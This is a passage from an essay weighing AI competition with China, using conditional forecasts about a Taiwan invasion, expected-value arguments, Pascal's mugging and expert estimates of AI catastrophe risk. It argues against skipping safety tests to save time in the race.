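Forecasters already answer conditional questions about China. In July 2025, Sentinel, a forecasting group that watches for global catastrophes, put the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2027 at 11.5% if Japan said it would not intervene, and at 22% if President Trump or the defence secretary said the United States would not. Such forecasts are useful, but they don't isolate causes, because a president might make that announcement only if relations with Taiwan had already collapsed for other reasons. Also, nobody can score a forecast if its condition never comes true, so only one of the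 two answers to the fifth question can ever be tested.

### Small probabilities and large harms

Governments often spend money to prevent disasters that will probably never happen. The American nuclear regulator aims to keep the chance of serious damage to a reactor's core below one in 10,000 a year. On the low values in the worked example, a sole Chinese lead would bring a one in 1,250 chance of permanent loss. About a billion people live in the West, so in expected terms (the probability multiplied by the number of people affected) this equals the certain loss of freedom for 800,000 of them, before counting later generations. Someone who thinks permanent loss very unlikely can therefore still support efforts to prevent it.

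How much effort a policy is worth depends on how much it would reduce the risk, as well as on how large the risk is. Suppose tighter export controls cut the chance of a sole Chinese lead from 10% to 5%. On the high values, this would lower the probability of permanent loss by two percentage points, which would justify enormous effort. On the low values, it would lower the probability by 0.004 points, which might still justify moderate effort but would be a weak reason to accept a new danger of similar size.

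Efforts to stay ahead of China could create such dangers. The median LEAP expert gives a 10% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI progresses rapidly, compared with 2% if progress is slow. These figures don't prove that speed causes the extra risk, but experts on both sides said that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. A war over Taiwan is another danger. Joel McGuire and Lily Ottinger estimate in *Formosa* that a Chinese invasion would add about 1.5 percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe on that scale by 2100, mostly through nuclear war. If a policy meant to hold China back made an invasion ten percentage points more likely, it would add 0.15 points of catastrophic risk. That is nearly twice the probability of permanent loss on the low values, even assuming that China leads. A single estimate is thin evidence, but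 an argument based on a small chance of dictatorship should also count small chances of war.

The argument also fails if any probability above zero is enough, because whoever described the worst imaginable outcome would then win every debate, however weak their evidence. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which an unarmed mugger promises a reward so immense that even a minute chance of getting it seems to justify handing over a wallet. The one in 10,000 figure for a reactor comes from records of how often pumps and valves fail, whereas the 0.08% comes from four guesses, and a small change in each would make it several times larger or smaller. That makes it too uncertain to outweigh a measurable danger of similar size.

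Some precautions make sense across almost the whole range of values because they protect against criminals, other governments and ordinary accidents as well as China. These include fixing software flaws, guarding AI models against theft and finding other suppliers of critical minerals. But skipping safety tests to save a few months would mainly lengthen the lead over China, while increasing the risk from the AI itself. To justify that, someone would need to defend values much closer to the high ones and show that the months saved would keep China from leading.
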